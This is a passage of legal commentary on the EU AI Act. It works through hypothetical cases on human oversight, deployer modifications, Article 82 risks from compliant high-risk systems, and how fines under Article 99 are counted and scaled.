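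Laux and Ruschemeier also find it unclear how an authority could separate a provider's breach of Article 14(4)(b) from a deployer's breach of Article 26(2), because either the screen or the workload may have caused a missed mistake. Under the divided reading, the authority could have ordinary trained recruiters use the CV sorter under the conditions in the instructions. If they also miss most of the planted mistakes, the provider's measures are unsuitable. If they catch enough, the fault probably lies with the haulage firm. Both can be at fault, since a weak screen does not excuse a 36-second review. Under a subjective test the authority could skip this step, because the provider would be in breach either way.

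### A deployer that replaces the prescribed measure

The hospital group decides that spending three minutes on each rejection is a poor use of its six recruiters' time. It has two of them independently read every CV that the tool scores within ten points of the cut-off, and it stops reviewing the rest. The group becomes a provider only if this change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23), meaning an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.

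The new routine is probably not a substantial modification, because the software is unchanged. The definition covers a change "to an AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system, and a staff rota is not part of the machine. It could be argued that dropping a measure the provider left to deployers affects compliance, since those measures are part of how the system meets Article 14. But under a subjective test, treating a deployer's staffing as part of the system would have absurd results, because every resignation that weakened oversight could turn the deployer into a provider.

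The hospital may still be in breach of Article 26(1) because it is not following the instructions, even if its own method catches more mistakes. An authority may be reluctant to pursue a deployer whose applicants are better off, but the hospital would be safer if it kept the prescribed reviews as well or asked the provider to approve the alternative.

Now suppose the hospital's IT department changes the tool itself. It removes the panel that explains each score, because the recruiters find it slow, and lets the software send rejections without waiting for a click. If the provider did not plan for these changes, and overseers can no longer interpret the output or step in before a rejection goes out, the changes affect compliance with Article 14. The hospital then becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25(1)(b) and needs a new conformity assessment. As adopted in 2024, Article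 25(2) releases the original provider from its role for that particular system but requires it to cooperate and supply the necessary information.

The result would be different if the provider had built in both modes and assessed them. Under AESIA's guide, providers should supply the technical means for each level of autonomy, and deployers should choose between the levels. An employer that switches between modes the provider has already assessed does not substantially modify the system, though it may choose a level that its reviewers cannot manage.

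The choice of test affects one step in this analysis, whether compliance suffers. Suppose the IT department's change would prevent ordinary recruiters from using the tool properly, but the hospital's six specialists cope with it easily. Compliance suffers under the objective test because the expected deployer could no longer use the tool properly, but it does not suffer under the subjective test, and the hospital can remain a deployer. Once the hospital is a provider for its own use, the difference between the tests shrinks because the expected deployer is the hospital itself. The objective test may therefore require a new assessment that the hospital would pass.

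If the hospital bought the tool before December 2027 and the interface is rebuilt in 2028, the hospital may also lose the exemption for older systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, this exemption covers the operators of those systems.

### A compliant system that is dangerous at one site

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Suppose a provider sells AI software that controls the chlorine dose at waterworks, which is a high-risk use when the software is a safety component. If the dose looks wrong, the system alerts an operator, who has ten minutes to correct it. That is enough time at an ordinary plant, where treated water spends half an hour in a tank before it reaches a tap. But in one small town the tank is out of use for repairs and a bypass carries the water to the nearest houses in six minutes, so an overdose can reach them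 before the operator's ten minutes are up.

The authority first evaluates the system under Article 79. If it concludes that the provider should have foreseen a bypassed tank, the system fails the objective test as well, and the authority treats the matter as ordinary non-compliance. This would be likely in many real cases, since maintenance is predictable. Article 82 matters only if the authority accepts that the provider could not reasonably have anticipated the bypass.

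The authority then requires "the relevant operator" to remove the risk within a set period. The Act uses "operator" for deployers as well as providers, so the authority can choose whoever can act fastest. It can order the waterworks to switch to manual dosing until the tank is back in service, or order the provider to shorten the alert to three minutes. Any corrective action must cover all the affected systems that the operator has made available on the Union market, so the provider would have to find out which other plants have a bypass. The member state informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the national measure is justified.

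Under the objective test and the divided reading, all of this can happen without a finding that the provider broke the law. Under the subjective test, the software is non-compliant in this town because nobody there could oversee it effectively, and the case stays under Article 79. Residents are equally safe on either route if the authority acts promptly. The route affects whether the provider's product is found non-compliant and whether the provider may be fined.

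Article 82 gives the objective test some support. It addresses the complaint that this test leaves people unprotected at unusual sites, and it shows that the legislators expected some compliant systems to be dangerous. This support is limited because EU product legislation has long contained a similar clause, which also covers dangers that nobody knew about at the time of sale. Article 82 would therefore still have a purpose under a subjective test.

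There may also be a gap in enforcement, because EU market surveillance law measures risk in relation to a product's intended purpose or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. If the town's arrangement was unforeseeable, the provider's lawyer could argue that there is no risk in the legal sense. The authority would have to reply that supplying drinking water is the intended purpose. It could also turn to the deployer. A waterworks that knows about the six minutes has reason to consider that using the system may present a risk, so Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and report the risk, whether or not the provider could have known.

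### Fines

Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its obligations faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a breach of the duty on automation bias can lead to this fine under Article 99(4)(a), through the provider's general obligation in Article 16(a). The same maximum applies to deployers that breach Article 26 and notified bodies that breach their main duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

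The maximum fine is €24 million for a hospital group with a turnover of €800 million. It is €900,000 for a CV sorter provider with a turnover of €30 million, which is small enough for the lower limit, and €120,000 for a haulage firm with a turnover of €4 million. A first offence by a firm that cooperates is likely to bring a much smaller fine, since the authority must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, and what the firm did to limit the harm.

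When the authority sets the fine, it must also consider the firm's size and turnover. ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the new EU AI Act* reports that the Commission promises the same proportionality for the transparency rules already in force, where the ceiling is also €15 million or 3%. Because the haulage firm's limited means count at this stage, there is less reason to count them earlier, when the authority decides whether 36 seconds per applicant was enough.

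The choice of test affects how often a provider can be fined. Under the objective test, one bad design is most naturally a single infringement, wherever the provider sells it, and Article 99(7) requires each authority to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement. Under the subjective test, ten understaffed customers in ten member states might count as ten infringements, each with its own facts. The Act does not specify how an authority should count them.

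Under Article 99(7), an authority setting a fine also considers whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so what the company knew matters. The provider sold its tool to the care-home operator after reading in the operator's letter that the last recruiter would have one minute per file. That knowledge would count against the provider, but only if the sale was an infringement. It is one under the subjective test but may not be under the objective test.

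A provider that invents an expected deployer to make compliance easier risks a separate fine for misleading the authority. Article 99(5) allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A provider could be fined on this ground if its file describes six trained recruiters per customer but its sales records show mostly one-person offices.

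Public bodies may escape fines, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine them. Suppose the welfare agency doubles the number of claims each caseworker handles, and reviews become too short to catch the system's errors. In a country that exempts public bodies from fines, the agency would pay nothing, but under a subjective test its supplier, which had no control over the workload, could still be fined for the same shortfall.
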